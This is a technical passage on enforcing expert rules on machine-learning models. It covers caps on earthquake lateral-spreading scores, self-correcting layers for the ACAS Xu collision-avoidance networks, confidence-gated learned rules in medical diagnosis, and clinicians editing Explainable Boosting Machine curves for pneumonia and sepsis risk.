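4. Only x₂ is inside R. This cannot happen, because R would then also contain x₁, which has weaker shaking.

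The region of A contains every level of shaking, and those of C and D contain every level below 0.35 g, so all three meet the condition. Each cap keeps a monotone score monotone, so the caps can be applied one after another. The proof applies to each pair of inputs separately, so it also shows that these caps add no new violations of B to a model that already violates it on other pairs.

A rule about a middle band of shaking can break B. Suppose someone adds the rule "on flat ground, never predict spreading between 0.40 and 0.45 g", perhaps because no flat site in the data spread at those levels. Take a flat site with rising scores:

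| Shaking | Model's score | Score with the cap | Prediction with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 g | 0.2 | 0.2 | spreading |
| 0.42 g | 0.3 | 0 | no spreading |
| 0.48 g | 0.5 | 0.5 | spreading |

The capped model predicts spreading at 0.38 g but not at 0.42 g. This is the fourth case in the proof, which breaks monotonicity whenever the score at the weaker level is above 0. Extending the rule to all shaking below 0.45 g would restore monotonicity, but only an expert can say whether the extended rule is true.

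The cap must also leave scores below 0 unchanged. Suppose a site more than 2.5 km from a free face scores −2 at 0.34 g and −1.5 at 0.36 g. Setting every score in the region of C to 0 would change these scores to 0 and −1.5, which violates B even though the prediction is "no spreading" both times.

The same argument works for the other features. A's region contains every greater depth, C's every greater distance and D's every gentler slope. Each region extends in the direction in which the score should fall, so the caps also preserve the fully constrained EBM's other monotone constraints. A rule that requires a prediction of spreading must instead raise scores to a minimum just above 0. Its region must extend in the direction in which the score should rise, so it must contain every stronger level of shaking.

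### What the caps would cost

The EBM with a constraint on shaking alone already satisfies B. Adding the two caps would make it satisfy all four requirements, which none of Kumar's five models does. Its accuracy would probably stay close to 70.5%, above the 67.2% of the fully constrained EBM, because the capped regions contain very few sites. If B is not essential, the unconstrained XGBoost model with the same caps would satisfy A, C and D at close to 82.5% accuracy. Almost all the accuracy lost in the study therefore comes from making the score monotone, especially in shaking.

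Only four training sites lie in the region of C, and none of them spread. One of the four also lies in the region of D. A rule that is right for every case in its region can only correct errors, as in the Iris example, so these caps cannot lower accuracy on the training data. But four sites are little evidence for the rule, because even a true exception rate of 53% would leave about a 5% chance of seeing no exceptions among them, so the justification for C has to come from engineering knowledge.

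Kumar does not report how many sites lie in the region of A, but the notebook *Exploratory Data Analysis (EDA) for Liquefaction Assessment* has enough data to set an upper limit. In it, 66 sites have a groundwater depth more than three standard deviations from the average. The average is 2.08 m and the standard deviation is 0.64 m, so these sites are either shallower than about 0.15 m or deeper than about 4.0 m. The shallowest site in the data is at 0.37 m, so all 66 must be in the deeper group. At most 66 sites, or 0.9% of the data, can therefore be deeper than 5 m. Even if the cap made a correct prediction wrong at all of them, accuracy over all the sites would fall by at most 0.9 points. The notebook does not show how many of the 66 sites spread.

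Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. All three rules forbid predicting spreading, so a cap can only remove warnings. If a rule is wrong about a site, the result is a missed hazard.

### Where the thresholds come from

The numbers in A, C and D are judgements about Christchurch. For A, Kumar cites earlier work that found liquefaction has a negligible effect at the surface once the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, and he chose 5 m to be cautious. For C, he chose a level of shaking just below 0.37 g, the lowest at which anyone had confirmed spreading in the city, and a distance beyond the furthest documented spreading. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* examined four areas along the Avon River where the ground movement reached between 100 m and a little over 600 m inland, well within the distance he chose.

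A distance rule also depends on which streams the map includes. Hsiao and colleagues (2024) examined a site listed as 2,104 m from the river that had moved by 0.388 m, although the model predicted no spreading. The site lies along the Shirley stream, a small watercourse that the distance calculation had left out. Shaking there was 0.367 g, so requirement C would not have applied. But if a site near another unmapped stream had a listed distance of 2.6 km and shaking of 0.34 g, the cap would suppress a correct warning.

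Kumar advises engineers at other sites to set their own thresholds. Requirement B has no threshold. He derives it from the physics of soil and expects it to hold at any site, but it is the only one of the four requirements that a cap cannot enforce.

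## Aircraft collision avoidance: correcting outputs that break an ordering rule

Capping the score works for Kumar's earthquake models because they produce a single score and compare it with 0. A classifier with several classes usually gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest, so a rule about its predictions has to be about the order of the scores. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks for Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a self-correcting layer to a trained classifier. The layer rearranges the scores whenever their order breaks a rule. The paper's classifiers are neural networks, but the layer needs only the input and the class scores, so it could also follow a random forest or a boosted ensemble.

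### The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu

One test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It guides one aircraft, the ownship, away from another, the intruder. It regularly issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

The developers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft computers, while a later design with neural networks needs only about 3 MB. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes this later design, which chooses between 45 small networks according to the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at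 the same altitude.

The networks only approximate the table, so they can give advice that the table would not. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that checks neural networks much as VoTE checks tree ensembles, and used ACAS Xu as its case study. One requirement from this research is that the system must command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, which means that "clear of conflict" must not rank first among the scores.

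### Rules about the order of scores

Leino and colleagues call such rules safe-ordering constraints. Each has the form

P(x) ⇒ Q(y),

where P is a condition on the input x and Q is a requirement on the class scores y. Q consists of comparisons such as y₁ < y₂, joined by "and" or "or". To say that class 1 must not rank first among three classes, an expert writes "y₁ < y₂ or y₁ < y₃". To say that it must rank first, she writes "y₂ < y₁ and y₃ < y₁".

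The "must not rank first" rule leaves the choice among the other classes to the model, whereas the full override by weight in the Iris example fixes a single class. A rule can also apply to lower ranks, for example if a pilot sees the two highest-ranked advisories. All these rules are pointwise properties.

### How the layer corrects an output

The correction has four steps:

1. The layer finds the active rules, meaning those whose condition holds for the input. If the scores already satisfy them, it leaves the scores unchanged.
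2. Otherwise, it looks for an order of the classes that satisfies all the active rules together. Where a rule contains "or", there are several options to try. An option is impossible if its comparisons form a circle, such as y₁ < y₂ and y₂ < y₁.
3. If some permitted order keeps the model's first choice in first place, the layer uses such an order. It then gives the highest score to the first class in the new order, the next highest to the second, and so on.
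4. If no order satisfies the rules, it reports a failure instead of a prediction.

Suppose a simplified system has three advisories, "clear", "left" and "right", and two rules:

- The approach rule applies if the intruder is roughly ahead and getting closer. "Clear" must then score below "left" or below "right".
- The side rule applies if the intruder is to the left of the ownship's course. "Left" must then score below "right".

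The network gives "clear" a score of 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.1. The result depends on which rules are active:

| Active rules | Clear | Left | Right | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | clear |
| Side rule | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | clear |
| Both rules | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | right |

With only the side rule active, the layer swaps the two lower scores and the prediction stays the same. With both rules active, "right" must come first, because the side rule puts it above "left" and the approach rule keeps "clear" out of first place. The rules allow either order for the other two, so the layer can keep the network's order, with "clear" ahead of "left".

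The corrected scores are no longer estimates of anything. The network gave "right" a score of 0.1, and the correction replaced it with the 0.6 that the network had given "clear". Using that 0.6 as a measure of confidence in a later component would be a mistake.

If a second intruder on the right activates the opposite side rule, "right" must also score below "left". No order satisfies both side rules, so the layer reports a failure. An aircraft in flight still needs an instruction, so it is important to find such conflicts beforehand. A program can do this without analysing the network, by checking every order of the advisories against every combination of active rules. Five advisories have 120 possible orders and ten rules have at most 1,024 combinations, which gives at most 122,880 cases. If every combination that can occur has a permitted order, the layer will never report a failure, whatever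 the network's scores are.

### Ties in a random forest

A forest's vote counts are whole numbers, so they often tie. If three trees each vote for a different class, the counts are [1, 1, 1], and no rearrangement puts one class strictly below another. The layer would have to return an ordering of the classes instead of scores, or add a small amount to some of the scores to separate them.

Rearranging the votes handles a unanimous vote for a forbidden class better than the veto by multiplication, which turned [0, 0, 3] into three zeros. It gives all three votes to a permitted class, so the forbidden one cannot win. As with the veto by subtraction, the expert should name a default among the permitted classes.

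### Why accuracy cannot fall

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer preserves the original network's accuracy if the true class of every input can rank first without breaking a rule. The proof relies on step 3.

When the network classifies an input correctly, its first choice is the true class, and by the assumption some permitted order puts this class first. The layer therefore keeps it first, so every correct prediction stays correct and the correction cannot lower accuracy. It can raise accuracy but is not guaranteed to. If only the approach rule is active in the example, either "left" or "right" may rank first, so the layer may replace a wrong advisory with "left" when the correct one is "right".

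Any permitted order would make the output safe, but some would reduce accuracy. Suppose "right" must not be last, and the scores are 0.5 for "left", 0.3 for "clear" and 0.2 for "right". Moving "right" to first place satisfies the rule but changes the prediction. Moving it only above "clear" also satisfies the rule and keeps "left" first. A layer that used the first permitted order it found could therefore make a correct prediction wrong unnecessarily.

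The proof fails without the assumption about true classes. Suppose a network is right on 950 of 1,000 test cases, but a rule forbids the true class in 20 of those 950. The layer has to change all 20 predictions, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% unless other corrections make up for it. In these cases either the rule or the label is wrong, and the layer cannot determine which.

For ACAS Xu, the true class is the advisory in the original table, so engineers can test the assumption by comparing each table entry with the rules. This is rarely possible in fields without a complete list of right answers.

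By construction, the corrected outputs break no rules, provided the layer does not report a failure. The added running time depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network. Leino and colleagues measured less than a millisecond of added time on a graphics processor, even for networks with millions of parameters.

### Correcting towards the table

ACAS Xu has a table of right answers, so one can also correct its networks without writing any rules. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run a network on every entry of such a table and store the entries it gets wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if none match, much like the input filter for house prices.

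The method was tested on two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. In the best configurations, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data. The network and the stored errors together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, but the proof does not cover the states between those points, where a real aircraft will usually be. An earlier version by other researchers covered them by using formal verification to check the network over whole boxes of states. That version was limited to fixed speeds and to aircraft already at the same altitude.

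### Correcting after training or during it

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, object to methods that change a network's outputs only once it is in use. They make the correction part of the network during training, so that the training algorithm can take its effect into account. Their correction also works with numerical outputs, where the size of a value matters and not just its rank. For a single requirement a · y ≤ b, it replaces the output y with

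y − a × max(a · y − b, 0) / ‖a‖².

If the output already meets the requirement, the maximum is 0 and the output stays the same. Otherwise, the formula moves the output just far enough to meet the requirement. For example, if the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, [3, 5] becomes [4, 4]. Both a and b may depend on the input, and an extended formula handles several requirements at once.

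In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The average squared error was 0.16 with the correction and 1.85 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network had no correction, so this difference combines the effects of correcting the outputs and of training with the correction in place.

A later comparison found that training with a correction layer can lower accuracy. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with several yes/no outputs and logical rules connecting them. They compared CCN+, a correction layer that takes part in training, with a solver that corrects a trained network's prediction by changing as few outputs as possible. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a network without correction.

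| Rules per output | CCN+ | Solver | Predictions that broke a rule before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | +3.9% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +2.9% | 8.7% |
| 4 | −1.6% | +1.6% | 4.0% |

The figures for CCN+ are close to their margins of error, but with 16,000 training examples its loss of 1.3% was about twice the standard error. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that CCN+ performs worse because it corrects outputs one at a time instead of looking for the nearest permitted combination.

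The accuracy theorem suggests another reason. In these tasks, every correct answer satisfies the rules, and a prediction counts as accurate only if all its outputs are right. The solver therefore never changes an accurate prediction, so it cannot lower a given network's accuracy. CCN+ lacks this guarantee because it changes what the network learns.

The solver's advantage shrank from 6.1% with 400 training examples to 1.7% with 16,000. The most accurate model had no access to the rules and predicted the outputs one at a time, basing each on the ones before it. With two rules per output, it gained 7.5%, but 1.1% of its predictions still broke a rule. It would still need a solver to guarantee that its predictions follow the rules.

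The order in which corrections are applied also matters. *PoSafeNet* (2026) reports a driving test in which a system corrected its steering for one requirement after another, to avoid obstacles and stay in its lane. In the wrong order, the corrections made it much worse at avoiding collisions, although each requirement could be met on its own. The self-correcting layer avoids this problem because it looks for an ordering of the outputs that satisfies all the active rules together.

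### Correct advisories and unsafe flights

Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and the system alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. Each advisory commands a turn, so each satisfies the approach rule. But a strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so the ownship turns 3 degrees one way and then 3 degrees back. It stays on almost the same course and may hit the intruder without breaking the rule.

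Proving that a flight is safe requires modelling the movement of the aircraft and the sequence of advisories. Bak and Tran modelled both for the original ACAS Xu networks. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart. For each one, their program calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advisory that led there. It repeated this step until no earlier position was possible or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and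 headings before passing them to the networks.

It usually found a near-collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed flights with the original networks and no rounding, and these also ended in near-collisions:

- In one, a fast intruder approached a slow ownship. The system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way.
- In another, the intruder came from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path. The system turned the ownship back into the path.
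- In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where its numerical value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

A rule that requires a turn would not have prevented the first near-collision, since the system did command a turn, or the second, in which turning was the mistake.

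Random simulation rarely finds such flights. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference changed during the flight, the average was 0.07, so nearly all batches must have contained none.

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. One proof, for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, took 32 minutes. Another, with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, took about a minute. Both proofs apply to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, not to the original networks.

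### Rules that do protect a whole flight

A rule about single outputs can guarantee safety over time if it comes from a proof about the movement. Min and Azizan use a control barrier function for this, a number h that stays at or above 0 as long as the system is safe. The rule limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h, for some fixed α > 0.

If a vehicle is driving towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and α is 0.5 per second, the rule limits its approach speed to 50 m per second at 100 m, 5 m per second at 10 m, and zero at the wall. A vehicle that follows the rule at every moment never hits the wall, even though each check uses only its present state. The vehicle must also be able to follow the rule. If its brakes are too weak to slow it this quickly, no physically possible output satisfies the rule.

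Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around two obstacles. Their network, trained with the correction, never broke the rule and scored an average of 519 per trip, where lower is better. Correcting a controller designed without regard to the obstacles was also safe but scored 948. An ordinary network scored 422 but broke the rule. These results give some support to the objection to correcting outputs afterwards, because a controller that doesn't take the obstacles into account cannot plan a low-scoring route around them.

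*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an existing proof of which climb and descent advisories are safe in each situation. Given that proof, it is enough to check that a network chooses only permitted advisories, without simulating the flight again. The proof could also supply the rules for a self-correcting layer, which would require at least one permitted advisory to rank above all the forbidden ones in each situation.

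The guarantee then depends on how well the proof's assumptions match real flights. If the proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, as Bak and Tran did, an intruder that turns can still cause a collision even when the layer works as designed. *CAffNet* (2026), which builds numerical limits into a neural network, also warns that its guarantees do not ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate.

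## Medical diagnosis: rules that act only when the model is unsure

The self-correcting layer acts whenever the scores break a rule, however far apart the scores are. In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) instead let rules replace a classifier's answer only when its confidence is low. They tested this on five medical data sets, including ones on autism screening, kidney disease, heart disease and breast cancer. The most striking result was on the autism data, where adding the rules raised the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) from 72.6% to 94.0%. An SVM is a classifier that places a boundary between the classes as far as possible from the examples on either side.

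A program called FOLD-R++ learned these rules from data, so they are not expert rules, although hand-written rules could replace them in the same system. The difference matters for safety because a rule learner, like a forest, cannot learn about kinds of cases missing from its training data. It can also repeat a misleading pattern in the data, such as the lower death rate of asthma patients in a well-known set of pneumonia records.

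### Rules with exceptions

FOLD-R++ produces default rules, which are general statements with exceptions. *FOLD-R++* (2021), the paper that introduced the program, illustrates them with birds. A bird flies unless it is abnormal, and a penguin is abnormal. In answer set programming, a language for logical rules, this takes two lines:

flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).

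Here, "not" means "there is no proof that", so a bird of unknown species counts as one that flies. Similarly, a missing test result in a medical rule can have the same effect as a normal one, because neither proves the exception.

To learn a rule, the program adds conditions until the rule covers many patients with the diagnosis and few without it. It then looks for conditions that pick out those without it and adds these conditions to the rule as an exception. It classifies patients whom no rule covers as negative.

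A hypothetical rule for autism screening might predict autistic traits if the answers to questions 5 and 9 both point to them, unless the answer to question 6 does not. For each patient, the program can print a proof that lists the conditions met and the exceptions that did not apply. A doctor can check every line against the patient's record and edit any rule she thinks is wrong.

The proof explains only the rules' answer. If the classifier's answer stands and the rules agree with it, the proof does not show how the classifier reached that answer.

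### The confidence test

The classifier first predicts a class and gives a confidence, which for a random forest is the share of trees that voted for that class. The rules may replace the prediction only if the confidence is below 0.6.

With two classes, this is almost the same as adding a small expert weight to a forest's vote shares. A confidence of 0.6 means the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the winning class leads by 0.2. Adding a weight of 0.2 to the class chosen by the rules would change the same predictions, apart from exact ties. In the Iris example, the weight had to be above 1 to guarantee that the rules' class was predicted.

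Suppose a clinical rule forbids the prediction "healthy" for anyone with a certain finding. Three patients have this finding, and a forest of 100 trees classifies all three as healthy:

| | Trees voting "healthy" | Confidence | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 55 | 0.55 | ill |
| Patient 2 | 90 | 0.90 | healthy |
| Patient 3 | 100 | 1.00 | healthy |

With the confidence test, the rule corrects the first prediction, but the other two still violate it. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would let the rule correct the prediction for patient 2 but not for patient 3. Only a threshold above 1 would cover every patient, and the rule would then apply regardless of the model's confidence.

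A model can be highly confident even where it had no training data. In the pump example, the tree predicted "run" at 200 degrees with the same confidence as for a cool pump, so a confidence test would have kept the safety rule from acting.

### Results by classifier

Wielinga and Heyninck randomly divided each data set into training and test cases ten times. They compared each classifier with and without the rules on the same divisions, using a paired t-test. The test statistic is the average of the ten differences in accuracy divided by s/√10, where s is their standard deviation. With ten differences, a value above about 2.26 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. But the test assumes that the differences are independent, and all ten divisions reuse the same patients, so borderline results are less certain than they look.

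The random forest did not improve significantly on any data set, and two of its results became significantly worse. The confidence test leaves little room for improvement when a model is already good. Suppose 5% of a forest's predictions have a confidence below 0.6, and 55% of these are right. Even perfect rules would then raise the overall accuracy by only 2.25 percentage points. Imperfect rules can easily do harm, because with two classes every replacement either corrects an error or creates one. Wielinga and Heyninck found replacements of both kinds.

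The rules never changed a prediction of the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which picks the most common class among the k most similar training patients. This is probably because its confidence, the winning class's share of the votes, could not fall below the 0.6 threshold. With five neighbours, a common default, the winning class has at least three of the five votes, which is exactly 0.6. With one or three neighbours, the lowest possible confidence is higher.

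### Where the gain on the autism data came from

The SVM's accuracy of 72.62% is close to that of predicting "no autistic traits" for everyone. *ASD-Bench* (2026) reports that about 74% of people in the cleaned adult data belong to this class.

The SVM's F1 score also suggests that it had almost certainly learned to give everyone the same answer. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's members that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a classifier always predicts a class that makes up a share p of the cases, its precision is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.7262 this gives 84.14%, and the SVM's reported F1 was 84.13%.

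An SVM can do far better on such data. *Detecting Autism Spectrum Disorder using Machine Learning* (2020) describes an earlier comparison of eight methods on the adult data in which the SVM was the most accurate. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers, reached 97.14% in *An Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Early Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2023). The SVM may have failed here because of unsuitable settings or unscaled features.

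The learned rules alone were 93.40% accurate, so the combination beat them by only 0.6 points. Most of the 21-point gain came from replacing a failed classifier's answers with the rules' answers.

The gain also depended on the SVM having low confidence in most of its errors. To raise accuracy by 21.4 points, the rules had to correct at least 78% of those errors, and they could only correct predictions with a confidence below 0.6. If the SVM had assigned every prediction a confidence of 0.73, matching its accuracy, the rules would never have acted.

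Leakage, where information about the test answers gets into training, could also have raised the scores. *ASD-Bench* removed 380 adult records (54.0%) as duplicates. If copies of a record are in both the training and test data, a learner can do well by memorizing them. The severity of this problem depends on how duplicates are defined, since two people can give the same ten answers. Duplicates could have inflated the rules' 93.4%, but they don't explain why the SVM did so badly.

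Another possible leak is in the labels. A program, not a doctor, assigned them by adding up the answers to the ten questions and comparing the total with a threshold. The data set includes this total as a column, so a rule could classify everyone correctly with a single test on it. The learned rules made errors, so they were probably learned without it.

Without the total, counting is awkward to express in rules about single answers. Listing all the ways to reach six points out of ten takes 210 combinations, while logistic regression only requires similar weights for the ten answers. A clinician who knew how the questionnaire works could also have written a rule that adds up the answers, and it would have matched every label.

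Wielinga and Heyninck chose the threshold of 0.6 in "preliminary evaluations". If those evaluations used the same patients as the final tests, this choice would have made the results look somewhat better, though hardly by 21 points.

The rules alone were about 62% accurate on the kidney data, whereas *FOLD-R++* reports 99% accuracy for the same program on kidney data. Such a large gap suggests a problem in preparing the data or training the rules. The two papers also give different sizes for the heart data (303 and 270 patients) and the breast cancer data (569 and 699). Several data sets have similar names, so the two papers may have used different ones.

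### What calibration would repair

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Even a calibrated classifier is therefore wrong on 10% of these predictions, and rules that act only when confidence is below 0.6 will not correct any of them.

Calibration makes it possible to estimate how many errors will get through. It also helps in choosing the threshold, but it is not enough by itself. When there are two possible classes and the model and the rules disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the rules disagreed with the model in 100 separate test cases where its confidence was between 0.7 and 0.8, and the rules were right in 60 of them. Letting the rules override the model in these cases would have corrected 60 errors and created 40, so a threshold of 0.6 would be too low. The model's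 calibration over all its predictions does not reveal this, because disagreement with the rules is a sign that the model may be wrong.

Calibration over all patients also doesn't ensure calibration among the patients a rule covers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 fall inside the rule's region. If the model is wrong on all 50 and on another 50 elsewhere, it is still right 90% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. An engineer could calibrate the model separately inside the region if there were enough cases there, but there seldom are for rare, dangerous situations.

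### Which rules need a confidence test

Applying a rule regardless of the model's confidence guarantees that the system follows it, even where the rule is wrong. FOLD-R++ gives an answer for every patient, so without a confidence test its rules would replace the classifier entirely. On the autism data, rules with 93% accuracy would replace a logistic regression with about 97%, if results from the two studies are comparable. With rules that make that many errors, it makes sense to test when to use them.

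A rule that forbids a dangerous prediction, by contrast, must hold without exception. A system can use both kinds if it applies the learned rules first, subject to the confidence test, and the expert's prohibitions last. *CON-FOLD Explainable Machine Learning with Confidence* describes a related rule learner that lets the user supply both fixed rules and rules it may modify. The learner also gives each learned rule its own confidence, which a designer could compare with the classifier's confidence instead of using one threshold for all rules.

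### A proposal for dementia care

Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Black-Box AI* for rules that clinicians write and maintain. A model may estimate a patient's risk of developing Alzheimer's disease at 85%, but the doctor cannot tell from this number whether depression, sleep apnoea or heavy drinking could explain the memory problems. The researchers propose a rule layer as a "wrapper" around the model to correct its errors, explain the result and suggest the next step, such as a brain scan.

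One of their rules concerns p-tau217, a protein in the blood that can indicate Alzheimer's disease. If the level is high but the patient has had a traumatic brain injury, the system should consider the injury as a possible cause before concluding that the patient has Alzheimer's. A model could miss this if such patients were rare in its training data.

Kang and colleagues compare such cases to psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" problem. A formula may be good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. The formula's confidence does not fall, because the leg is not among its inputs. For the same reason, a rule about brain injuries must be able to override a confident model. With the threshold of 0.6, the rule could never correct a prediction made with 85% confidence.

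Clinical advice also needs rewording before a program can enforce it. Another of the paper's rules is a warning against diagnosing dementia from a raised level of NfL alone when the patient is under 40 and has a normal memory test. NfL is a protein that damaged nerve cells release. "Alone" refers to the reasons for the diagnosis, and a prediction doesn't include its reasons. An enforceable version would be "if the patient is under 40, the memory test is normal and NfL is the only abnormal finding, never predict dementia".

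Kang and colleagues propose the combination but do not build or test a system, so the paper offers no evidence that it works. They review earlier research, and their sample report for a dementia patient is invented. They cite a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but that trial did not test expert rules.

Kang and colleagues' best precedent is PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that added comments to laboratory results. Pathologists maintained its roughly 950 rules without programmers and checked new rules against earlier cases to avoid contradictions. This shows that clinicians can maintain a large set of rules, but PEIRS had no learned model to correct. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such systems succeeded only in a few well-defined fields, partly because collecting and updating the rules takes so much work. They also warn that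 conflicts between the rules and the model are hard to resolve, and they do not specify which should prevail.

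## Pneumonia risk: clinicians editing a learned ensemble

Clinicians can edit some ensembles directly, as well as add rules around them. The best-known example of why they might need to is a model that learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes how this happened and how to fix it.

### A true pattern and a dangerous prediction

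In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

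The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients.

To decide whether to admit asthma patients, a hospital needs to know what would happen to them at home, which the records do not show. Suppose 5% of them die in intensive care and 20% would die at home (both figures are invented). If every asthma patient in the data received intensive care, a model can only learn the 5%. More records would make this estimate more precise, and test cases from the same hospitals would confirm it. A hospital that followed the model would send asthma patients home, without the care that had kept their risk low.

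The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone can change its weight for asthma from negative to zero or positive.

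Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Of these patients, 10.86% had died. The models trained on 9,847 patients and had the following results on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| One curve per feature | 0.854 |
| One curve per feature and ten pair terms | 0.858 |

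The differences are small, but the two models built from curves, which a person can read and edit, did best.

### How an Explainable Boosting Machine is built

The last model in the table is of the same type as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) from the earthquake study. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, published the first software under that name. An EBM's score is

s = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

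where β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for one feature and fᵢⱼ is the table for a pair of features. Hsiao and colleagues explain the training step by step:

1. The score starts as the same constant for everyone, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of positive cases. For the pneumonia data this is about −2.1.
2. The algorithm fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors, using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of its output to the score. It then does the same with the second feature, and so on.
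3. It repeats this cycle up to several thousand times, which gradually builds the curves.
4. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the errors still left, and builds a table for each of the best pairs in the same way.
5. Finally, it shifts every curve and table so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds the difference to the constant.

InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes each term as a lookup table after training. The asthma term has two entries, one for patients with asthma and one for those without. A person can edit these two numbers to change how asthma affects the model's predictions. In a random forest, the tests for asthma would be scattered over many branches that also test other features.

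Inspecting the curves also revealed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more intensive treatment, and would remove or edit both terms if an investigation confirmed this.

### Editing the curves with GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a browser tool for editing such models without programming. The user selects part of a curve and can then

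- drag it up or down,
- replace it with a straight line between its two ends,
- make it rise or fall throughout, with as little change as possible,
- level it to the value at one end or to its average, or
- delete its effect by setting it to zero.

After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients in a sample, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows which other features are unusual among the affected patients. The user can undo any edit, and the tool keeps a history of edits with a comment for each.

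Wang and colleagues, whose team included physicians, used the tool on the pneumonia model. The model's risk curve for age dropped sharply after 100, to the level of people 30 years younger. The team had no solid evidence that such old patients were safer, so they raised the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients, and the tool showed that women were overrepresented among them. Two of the 28 had survived but now counted as high risk. The team also deleted the effect of having asthma. They call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

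A second model predicted which children in a hospital needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data, including the test cases, covered 26,564 children. The model's risk curve dipped for temperatures of 103 to 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Most extremely low blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the physician raised the risk for them too, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. For prostate cancer screening, Wang and colleagues would instead put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Such edits therefore depend on both medical facts and how people weigh the two kinds of error.

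A large hospital planned to adapt the edited sepsis model, but Wang and colleagues report no results for patients. They also warn that the tool's checks may not prevent every harmful edit.

### What remains after deleting the asthma term

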